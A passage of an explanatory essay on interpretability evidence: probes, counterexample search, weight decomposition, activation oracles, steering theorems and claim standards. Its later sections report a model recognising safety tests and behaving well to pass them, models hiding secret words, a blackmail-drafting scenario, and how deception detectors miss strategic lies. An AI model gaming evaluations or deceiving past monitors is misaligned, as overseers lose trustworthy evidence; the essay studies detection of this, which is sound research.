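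Confounds are harder to find because the researcher has to think of them. The early-layer truth probes were almost perfect on their own family, and the problem appeared only when someone tried negated statements. An AUROC near 0 on a new family suggests a confound, since a direction unrelated to that family would give about 0.5. But if the confound is absent from the new family, the AUROC will also be about 0.5, as it would be if the new family used a different representation. Rebalancing the first family is then the better check. For example, once negated statements are added to the plain ones, a probe can no longer separate true statements from false ones by detecting whether the city and country belong together.

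A failed transfer is good evidence for a different representation only after these checks, and even then the failure may come from the labels. A set of true statements by a character who is supposed to lie could be labeled honest or dishonest, and the two choices give opposite results. Before fitting anything, it helps to write down what a correct detector should do with each family of prompts.

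## Looking for representations without hand-chosen prompts

A transfer table includes only the prompt families that researchers thought of. They can rely less on their own ideas by letting an algorithm search for prompts on which a direction fails, by analysing the model's weights, or by training a second language model to answer questions about activations, but all three approaches still require a source of texts.

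### Searching for disagreements

Suppose a researcher has a direction for anger. The most useful new prompt would be an angry text with a low reading along that direction, because it might contain a form of anger that the direction misses. To search for such texts automatically, the researcher needs a second opinion on whether a text is angry, which can come from a language model acting as a judge. A simple search would work like this:

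1. Take a pool of texts. For each text $x$, record the judge's probability $J(x)$ that it is angry, and the probability $D(x)$ that a classifier using only the direction would give.
2. Keep the texts with the largest $J(x) - D(x)$.
3. Have a language model write variations on them, score the new texts, and repeat.
4. Have people read the final texts, and compute a new direction from those that really are angry.

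This search looks for cases the direction misses, while checking the highest readings in natural text can only expose false positives. But the search also returns texts that the judge has mislabelled. Suppose the pool has 1,000 angry texts and 9,000 calm ones, the direction misses 5 per cent of the angry ones, and the judge wrongly labels 2 per cent of the calm ones as angry. If the judge labels all the missed texts correctly and the direction gives the calm ones low readings, the search returns 50 real misses and 180 errors by the judge. Repeated rewriting may make this worse, because any text that the judge mislabels as angry gets a high score.

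Optimisers often find loopholes in the task they are given. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, to look for prompts that would make a model produce the same replies as steering does. GEPA typically proposed prompts that contained part of the desired reply and asked the model to repeat it, but even these didn't reproduce the steered replies naturally.

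If a search finds nothing, suitable prompts may still exist. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) compared ways of recovering a prompt from its activations, a task that always has a correct answer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, an existing gradient-based search took over 6,000 seconds on average and recovered none of the prompts. The paper's own method, SipIt, recovered all of them exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

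SipIt succeeds because it can check one token at a time. The activation at a position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the method tries different first tokens until one gives the observed activation, then moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials for 20 tokens, instead of $50{,}000^{20}$. Whether a text is angry depends on the whole text, so a search for disagreements has no such intermediate check and is closer to the kind of search that failed.

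The search also can't find kinds of text that the model writing the variations never produces, so finding no counterexamples is only weak evidence that the direction is complete. The search can still be worth running, because one genuinely angry text with a low reading shows that the direction misses something.

### Features of the data and features of the model

Texts can also mislead a researcher by containing patterns that the model doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods that decompose activations one layer at a time are likely to find *features of the activations* instead of *features of the model*, which are the features the model uses in its computations.

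Their first example is a model that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes some function of them. All the inputs lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as independent. For instance, suppose the model computes $x+y$ and every input in the data satisfies $y = x^2$. The activations then lie on a parabola, and a sparse autoencoder could learn a feature for each piece of it. The parabola comes from the data, and the model would still output 7 if given 2 and 5, which are not on it. A researcher looking at the features might wrongly conclude that the model represents squares.

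A model that processes red and blue squares and circles might use colour and shape separately in its later layers. A sparse autoencoder with four features would still learn one for each combination, because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder might learn separate features for angry stories and angry dialogues even if later layers respond to anger the same way in both. Finding two features is therefore not enough to show that the model represents anger in two ways.

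The third example is a layer that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, so only one direction matters. The other nine are by-products of the calculation, but one can't tell this from the activations alone. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the right direction can be recovered here from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. This supports the essay's main point, since gradients contain information about what the model does next.

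The essay acknowledges that this argument is not conclusive. Its importance here also depends on the definition of a representation. The parabola counts as one under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, which requires the model to use the information.

Researchers can try to test whether a feature is genuine by changing the activation along it and watching the output, although it is often unclear what the output should be if the feature is genuine. They can also replace the model's weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. A pattern that still appears with random weights can't be evidence of something the model learned.

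### Decomposing the weights

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* suggests decomposing the weights directly, because they define the model's computation. One commenter on the essay objected that weights have no meaning for people without a distribution of inputs. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Similarly, if a set of weights detects some direction, people can only tell that it detects anger by finding out which texts produce activations along that direction.

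Current methods for decomposing weights use texts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presents a method for small models and toy problems. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version to decompose a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is still much smaller than the models people use as assistants.

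The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\mathbf{W} = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \boldsymbol{\Delta}.$$

Each *subcomponent* $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$ measures how far an activation points along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and adds that amount of $\mathbf{u}_c$ to the output. $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is the remainder. A second network then learns to predict how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing a subcomponent with importance 0, entirely or partly, should not change the model's output. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents matter at any one token.

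Bushnaq and colleagues require this to hold for any combination of unimportant subcomponents. Without that requirement, a decomposition could consist of a separate component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and does nothing else. This lookup table would contain no information about how the model works. Training can't test every combination, so it uses random ones and others that an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible.

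The finished decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 matter at a given token. In one matrix, six respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Nobody had to write prompts about emoticons to find them. But the reconstruction is far from exact:

| What runs | Loss on new text | Share of the original training needed for the same loss |
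|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| The same, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition also holds up poorly against a determined search for damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed using the KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. So some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents make a drastic difference when removed together. (They don't consider complete robustness necessary or even desirable, because an optimiser can exploit random interference that would hardly ever matter in practice.)

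The same problem appears in a single prediction. On a prompt where the model has to close an angle bracket, 14 subcomponents were enough to give the right answer without interference from the optimiser. The explanation failed completely when the optimiser controlled how much of the other subcomponents was left in. Whether an explanation seems complete can therefore depend on how strict the test is.

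The method depends on data because the second network learns the importance values from text in the Pile. If part of a matrix matters only in texts that the Pile doesn't contain, there is no training pressure to give it its own subcomponent, and it could remain in $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. Bushnaq and colleagues also count a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, which excludes any that matters on fewer than one token in a million. They suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to save computation, but say that this would not reveal all its subcomponents.

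Even so, weights have an advantage over recorded activations because the original matrix is complete. The decomposition's components and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ add up to it exactly, so a researcher can measure how large the remainder is. A researcher can't tell from recordings of anger in stories how much is missing from other contexts. A large remainder wouldn't identify the missing concept, though, and a small one could still contain something important for a rare text.

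### Asking a model about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. A researcher who suspects hidden anger could ask "Is the speaker concealing an emotion?" without collecting contrast pairs first. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each oracle started as a copy of the model it would examine.

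The researcher runs the model under study on a text and records one or more activations. The oracle then gets a prompt with the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. At each placeholder, the method adds the recorded vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}$ in an early layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

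The scaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, but it removes the information in the length of $\mathbf{v}$. If a strong and a weak emotion gave activations that differed only in length, the oracle would receive the same vector for both.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle learned to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone to use, and yes/no questions from seven datasets for tasks such as sentiment classification. It also learned to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. This last task needs no labels, so the researchers can generate as many examples as they like from any collection of text.

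Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with additional training, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original versions. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The corresponding scores on a test with hidden instructions were 59 and 52 per cent. Prompting the model directly worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests. More varied training data usually improved the oracles' results, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

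These are good results on unfamiliar cases, but the oracle still failed to name the secret word about four times out of five. Even if its answers show no sign of hidden anger, the activations may still contain a representation of it. The oracle also answers only the questions people ask, and only about texts they have run the model on, so they still have to choose prompts, though they don't have to label them.

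A positive answer has a different problem, which is that the oracle might have worked it out itself. Training the oracle to predict the preceding tokens teaches it to recover some of the text from the activations. If it recovers "I've asked you four times to move the fence", it can infer that the writer is annoyed even if the model under study did not. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

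### Different prompts give different activations

A theorem suggests that there is in principle no limit to what an oracle could infer in this way. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one over the random choice of a standard language model's initial weights, two different prompts give different activations at the last token.

Let $\mathbf{r}(s;\theta)$ be the final activation at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. For two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, define

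$$h(\theta) = \lVert\mathbf{r}(s;\theta) - \mathbf{r}(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The prompts collide if $h(\theta)=0$. The proof assumes that every part of the model is *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The common activation function GELU is real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two prompts don't collide, so $h$ can't be zero everywhere. Initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. The number of prompts up to a fixed length is finite, so the probability that any pair of them collides is also zero. It stays zero after a finite number of ordinary training steps, because a step can't map a region with volume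 into a set without any.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any of the models they tested. The smallest distance between two activations in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. They again found no identical activations.

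The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so an activation of 4,096 such numbers can take at most $65{,}536^{4096}$ values. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 4,200 tokens, so some of them must share an activation. Such pairs may be impossible to find in practice, though collisions are easier to observe with coarser rounding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions when activations are rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number in the deepest layers at 4 bits.

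Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that information about the prompt is still present in the activations when a probe fails to find it. This is a problem for the broad definition of a representation. If the last activation determines the whole prompt, it also determines whether the prompt has a prime number of letters, which the model has probably never computed. With an unlimited decoder, every activation would represent every property of its text. The broad definition is therefore useful only with a limit on the decoder, such as requiring a linear probe or a network of a stated size.

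### Steering reaches states that prompts don't

Most possible activations do not come from any prompt, because activation space is continuous and there are only finitely many prompts, each with its own activation. Mishra and colleagues used this to prove that adding a steering vector almost surely moves the model to a state that no prompt produces.

They prove it first for a random steering vector, then for a difference of means. The second proof needs at least two prompts with the concept and two without it. With only one of each, $a$ and $b$, the vector would be $\mathbf{h}(a)-\mathbf{h}(b)$, and adding it to the activation of $b$ would give exactly the activation of $a$. With larger sets, the question is whether

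$$g(\theta) = \lVert\mathbf{h}(s';\theta) - \mathbf{h}(s;\theta) - \mathbf{v}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

can be zero, where $s$ is the steered prompt and $s'$ is any other. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is an average of activations, so $g$ is also real-analytic in the weights. The rest of the argument is the same as before. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ isn't zero, which leaves only a set of weights with no volume.

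This relies on the assumptions of the earlier theorem and two more. At least one prompt with the concept must differ in length from one without it, and the prompts on one side must not all have the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues say this is true of all practical contrast sets. But prompts for chat models usually end with the same formatting tokens, and one step of the proof requires the final tokens to vary. This gap in the proof may be repairable, since identical endings on both sides tend to cancel in the subtraction.

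Someone could also choose a steering vector to turn one prompt's activation into another's. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two sequences of activations would then almost surely differ at the next token.

Together, the two theorems imply that the map from prompts to activations is *injective* but not *surjective*, meaning that different prompts always produce different activations, but some activations aren't produced by any prompt. Doubling whole numbers has the same two properties, since no two whole numbers have the same double and no whole number has 3 as its double.

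The second theorem is less informative than it may seem because it concerns only exact equality. Adding a billionth to one coordinate of an activation would almost surely also give a state that no prompt produces, but the change is too small to call that state unnatural. In practice, the distance from a steered state to the nearest natural one is what matters, and the theorem doesn't establish that distance or account for rounding.

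Mishra and colleagues therefore measured distances in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one vector that controls refusal and one for an "evil" personality, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but found no match for steered ones even at the first token. When they instead chose the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt, and the model responded to it normally. Steering had moved the activations considerably, but not close to those of a different prompt.

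SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones, placing up to 64 answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B often complied, much as it does under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without any examples. None of these searches rules out a prompt whose activations match the steered ones more closely, especially in larger models.

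Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a change in the activations, but not that any prompt causes that change. For example, ordinary prompts might produce changes along only one direction of a five-dimensional refusal cone. The other four directions would still be useful for controlling the model, but they wouldn't be evidence of four forms of refusal missing from the activations collected from prompts.

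It makes sense to limit "all of a concept's representations" to states that prompts can produce. If the phrase included every state that steering can reach, even running every possible prompt would not be enough to find them all. With the limit, at least one prompt can produce each missing representation, so a new prompt can disprove a claim of completeness. States that prompts can't produce still matter for the safety of models whose weights are public, because anyone with the weights can steer those models. Testing those states requires intervening on the activations.

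## What a finite set of prompts lets you claim

A paper can claim too much without using the word "all." If researchers can read anger from some activations with a probe, they might write that the model "encodes anger" along the probe's direction. Readers may take this to mean that the model uses that direction and has no other for anger. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study and attribute the result to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

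### Six claims and what they require

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept from activations on these prompts | It beats guessing on new prompts from the same families | Accuracy drops to guessing on new prompts, or after balancing a confound |
| The probe also works on other families | It does well, without refitting, on families absent from its training data | It fails on one of the named families, although that family's own probe works |
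| Changing the direction changes behaviour | Steering has a larger effect than equally large changes along control directions | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has the same effect |
| This is the only representation in the tested contexts | Leakage is no better than guessing on new data, for nonlinear probes as well as linear ones | A probe reads the concept from what lies outside |
| This is all of it, in every context | Nothing conclusive; a random sample without failures limits how often it can fail | One context in which the model represents the concept elsewhere |
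| The concept is absent | Nothing conclusive; low readings from a method that rarely misses the concept make it less likely | Any sound method that detects the concept |

The first three claims are that something exists, so a researcher can support them by producing it. The last three can't be supported this way because they are about everything the researcher hasn't found.

A claim in the table doesn't always require the ones above it. A direction can steer a model well in one family of prompts and be useless for reading the concept in another. Reading a concept from activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise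 the object.

To claim that a concept is absent from a whole model ("it has no representation of pain") or from one reply ("it isn't lying here"), you need a method that can detect every form the concept might take.

### A control for steering

The control in the third row matters because almost any large enough change to a model's activations affects its output. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how misleading a weaker control can be. He gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but the models rarely mentioned the cue when asked to explain their choice. He wanted to know whether the explanation still drew on the model's representation of the cue.

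In the most promising case, he found a direction that predicted the cue very well ($R^2$ of 0.95). In all three repetitions, intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But when he scrambled the labels for which answer the cue had named and fitted a new direction in the same way, that direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the cue's content. In a fourth model, one test did pass, but the changes to the activations were of unequal size, which could explain the difference.

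Eftekharizadeh concludes only that his tests did not establish that the explanations use the cue. The explanations might use it through a nonlinear representation or through parts of the model he didn't test.

### One counterexample is enough

A reported representation is complete if it accounts for the concept in every context where the concept occurs. A single exception refutes a claim of completeness, but success in 3,000 contexts can't prove it, because the representation may fail in an untested one. If there are no failures in the tested contexts, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, but only for contexts drawn from the same distribution.

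The same asymmetry applies to individual readings. Let $\phi(s)$ be the model's representation of a text $s$, and $p$ a probe that reads it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the rule as follows:

$$p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2)) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(s_1) \neq \phi(s_2),$$

but the reverse does not hold if the probe gives the same output for two different representations. In the made-up model with three forms of anger, the story direction gives a reading of 0 for a calm text at $(0,0,0)$ and also for hidden anger at $(0,0,2)$. A difference in readings proves that the model distinguishes two texts, whereas equal readings prove nothing unless the probe preserves everything in the representation. A single direction reduces thousands of numbers to one, so it can't do that.

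A counterexample still needs checking for a wrong label or a reading diluted by the text's length.

Claims about the form of representations have the same problem. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes the claim that *many* of a model's features are directions from the claim that *all* or nearly all of them are. The first claim has good support, but finding more such features adds little support for the second, because researchers find them with methods that look for directions. Even a complete list of directions could omit some of what a model knows, because the model might not represent all its knowledge explicitly. For example, it could move a chess knight correctly through a collection of separate habits, with no feature for the rule.

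### What a causal effect proves

Steering experiments show that a direction affects what the model does, but Joshi and colleagues use refusal to explain the limits of this evidence. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses, a researcher can say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against new ways of tricking the model. Researchers have found several refusal directions in the same models, which illustrates why any one of them may not be the only mechanism.

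Suppose the made-up model writes an angry reply whenever any of its three coordinates is above 1. Adding $(2,0,0)$ to a calm activation then produces an angry reply every time. The story direction is sufficient for an angry reply, but the experiment would give the same result if the other two coordinates had no effect.

Removing a direction provides different evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines three scores for this purpose. Let $M(x)$ measure the behaviour on prompt $x$, let $M_{-S}(x)$ be the same measure after replacing component $S$ with a neutral value, and let $M_{S}(x)$ be the measure after replacing everything except $S$. Averaging over a set of prompts $B$ gives

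$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_B[M_{-S}]}{\mathbb{E}_B[M]}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B[M_S]}{\mathbb{E}_B[M]},$$

$$\text{coverage} = \text{share of prompts in } B \text{ with } |M-M_{-S}| \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest effect that counts. This coverage is one way to estimate the share of contexts that a representation accounts for. However, the formula ignores the sign of the effect, so it also counts prompts where removing the component makes the behaviour stronger.

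Let $S$ be the story direction, let $M$ be 1 for an angry reply and 0 otherwise, and ignore noise. If the angry prompts are 90 per cent stories and 10 per cent dialogues, all three scores are 0.9. If the angry prompts are split equally among stories, dialogues and hidden anger, all three scores are one third. The model and the direction are the same in both cases, so a score of 0.9 is only meaningful alongside a description of $B$.

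If removing a component has little effect, the model may still have been using it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for removed attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this to zebra finches, whose song is disrupted at once when one brain region is silenced but recovers after permanent damage to that region. The immediate disruption came partly from the shock to connected circuits. The measured effect of an intervention therefore depends on both the removed part and how the rest of the system reacts to its removal.

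### Whether the evidence determines one explanation

Two different explanations might both pass every test above. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested the usual criteria for a good explanation on small, controlled models and found that more than one explanation met them at every stage of the process. We don't know how many rival explanations there are for a typical claim about a large model, but there is no obvious reason why size would remove them.

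Sparse autoencoders provide a simple example. If a dictionary $\mathbf{D}$ rebuilds an activation from feature values $\mathbf{f}$, then for any invertible matrix $\mathbf{A}$

$$\mathbf{D}\mathbf{f} = (\mathbf{D}\mathbf{A})(\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{f}).$$

The new dictionary $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{A}$ mixes the old features but reconstructs the activation equally well. Requiring few active features rules out many of these mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several solutions may still score about the same. More varied data can narrow the choice, for example texts in which concepts that usually occur together appear separately.

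When several explanations remain, *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends reporting them all and saying which conclusions hold under every one. For example, if related professions lie close together in every subspace that retains profession equally well, that finding is safer than one that depends on a particular subspace.

### Proposed standards of evidence

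In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to list the assumptions that connect their evidence to their conclusion. They say a paper should state whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, number its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they failed. For a steering result about anger, one assumption would be that the vector affects behaviour through anger rather than, say, a general increase in bluntness.

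Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a dedicated section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and abstracts don't normally show whether a paper has such a section. A smaller audit, which searched the main texts of ten papers, is more informative. None had a dedicated section, though six discussed assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately, so we can't use the result to estimate how common the problem is.

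Other proposals concern the tests a claim has to pass. *Prioritize Identifying Structure* says every proposed mechanism should come with at least one result that would rule it out, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a definition of mechanistic interpretability that requires testable predictions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests, as one possible goal for shared guidelines, that every confirmed claim also pass its tests on inputs from outside the original distribution. According to *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), even a component that matters for behaviour and carries readable information shouldn't get a label such as "the negation head" without further matched interventions.

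The measures also need testing. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja replaced parts of explanations of image classifiers with random values. An existing measure still gave a perfect score after they randomised the importance of each concept. Such a measure is unlikely to detect an incomplete explanation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* combines many of these ideas and asks researchers to report five kinds of evidence together, including completeness, stability under changes such as paraphrasing, and causal tests. It acknowledges that this would take a lot of work and that some of the thresholds are arbitrary. For most papers, more careful wording would be an easier first step.

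### Rewriting overstated claims

Three examples show the difference that wording can make. The first is "Qwen3-4B represents time horizon along a single direction." The experiments described earlier support something closer to this:

A logistic regression probe at layer 26 of Qwen3-4B, the best of 36 layers, was 99.2 per cent accurate at telling short-term from long-term options that only imply a time. It was more than 95 per cent accurate on options that state a time. A language model drafted both sets in the same short format, so the results do not cover longer texts or texts written by people.

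An invented study might claim, "Our direction fully captures anger." If the researchers had tested it on a random sample, they could write:

> At layer 20 of this model, a difference-of-means direction computed from stories and dialogues detected anger in all 300 angry messages that we drew at random from one month of English support chats. If the draws were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the direction misses less than 1 per cent of the angry messages in that month's chats. We did not test other languages or kinds of text.

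The last example is "Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't angry when it drafts the blackmail email." It claims absence on the basis of one low reading, and could become:

> We derived a difference-of-means vector for anger from generated stories, at the layer we used for all emotion vectors. Readings along this vector are low while Sonnet 4.5 drafts the email, but the vector largely misses anger that a character hides. Readings on the same text are high along a vector derived from dialogues with hidden anger. We did not test for other representations of anger.

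The longer versions are less exciting, but another researcher could use them to decide which prompts to try next. Most of the necessary details fit in a short checklist:

- the model and version, the layers and the token positions
- the number of prompts, and also of topics, templates, genres and writers
- what the negative examples contain: the opposite, a neighbouring concept or neither
- the method and its settings, and how many layers and settings the researchers tried before choosing
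- results for each prompt family, including at least one family that played no part in fitting
- retention and leakage on separate data, if the claim is about a whole subspace
- for steering, the size of the change and the effect of a direction fitted to scrambled labels
- the contexts that nobody tested, and a result that would refute the claim

### Whether anyone needs completeness

Many uses of interpretability don't require a complete account. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should judge their methods by how well they solve concrete tasks. Its main example, in which "partial understanding sufficed", is a safety audit of Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers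 at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single contrast pair and worked better than alternatives from sparse autoencoders.

The example is persuasive partly because the audit found something. Steering with an incomplete vector can reveal misbehaviour, provided that the steering itself didn't cause it, and Google DeepMind describes ruling that out as a core difficulty. But if the rate had stayed at 0 per cent, the model might have been well behaved or might have recognised the tests in a way the vector didn't affect.

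Leo Gao argued for more complete understanding in 2025. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises this position as the view that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, because it can't rule out hidden failures or deception. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if the same internal structure is responsible in both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the narrower point that a detector trained on simple lies might well work on strategic deception, but researchers currently have no way to test this.

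A calculation shows why the two uses differ so much. Suppose a share $d$ of replies is deceptive, and a detector flags a share $c$ of the deceptive replies and a share $f$ of the honest ones. The odds that an unflagged reply is deceptive are

$$\frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{1-c}{1-f}.$$

With $d$ and $f$ both at 1 per cent and $c$ at 95 per cent, the probability that an unflagged reply is deceptive is about 0.05 per cent. If a fifth of the deceptive replies take a form that the detector never flags, $c$ is really 76 per cent. The detector still finds about three quarters of the deceptive replies, which is useful to someone looking for examples to study, but the probability that an unflagged reply is deceptive rises almost fivefold, to about 0.24 per cent. If all of the model's deception takes this undetected form, a low reading is no evidence of honesty.

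Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk, warning that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team and Gao disagree mainly about where to put research effort. The team considers near-complete reverse-engineering far from achievable and only one bet among several. Gao also accepts that current tools fall far short, but wants to begin with loose measures of completeness and tighten them as methods improve.

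*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests using interpretability as one safeguard among several. If two detectors each miss 24 per cent of deceptive replies and their misses are independent, about 6 per cent of those replies will escape both. But two detectors trained on the same kinds of role-played lies may well miss the same replies, so as many as 24 per cent could still escape both.
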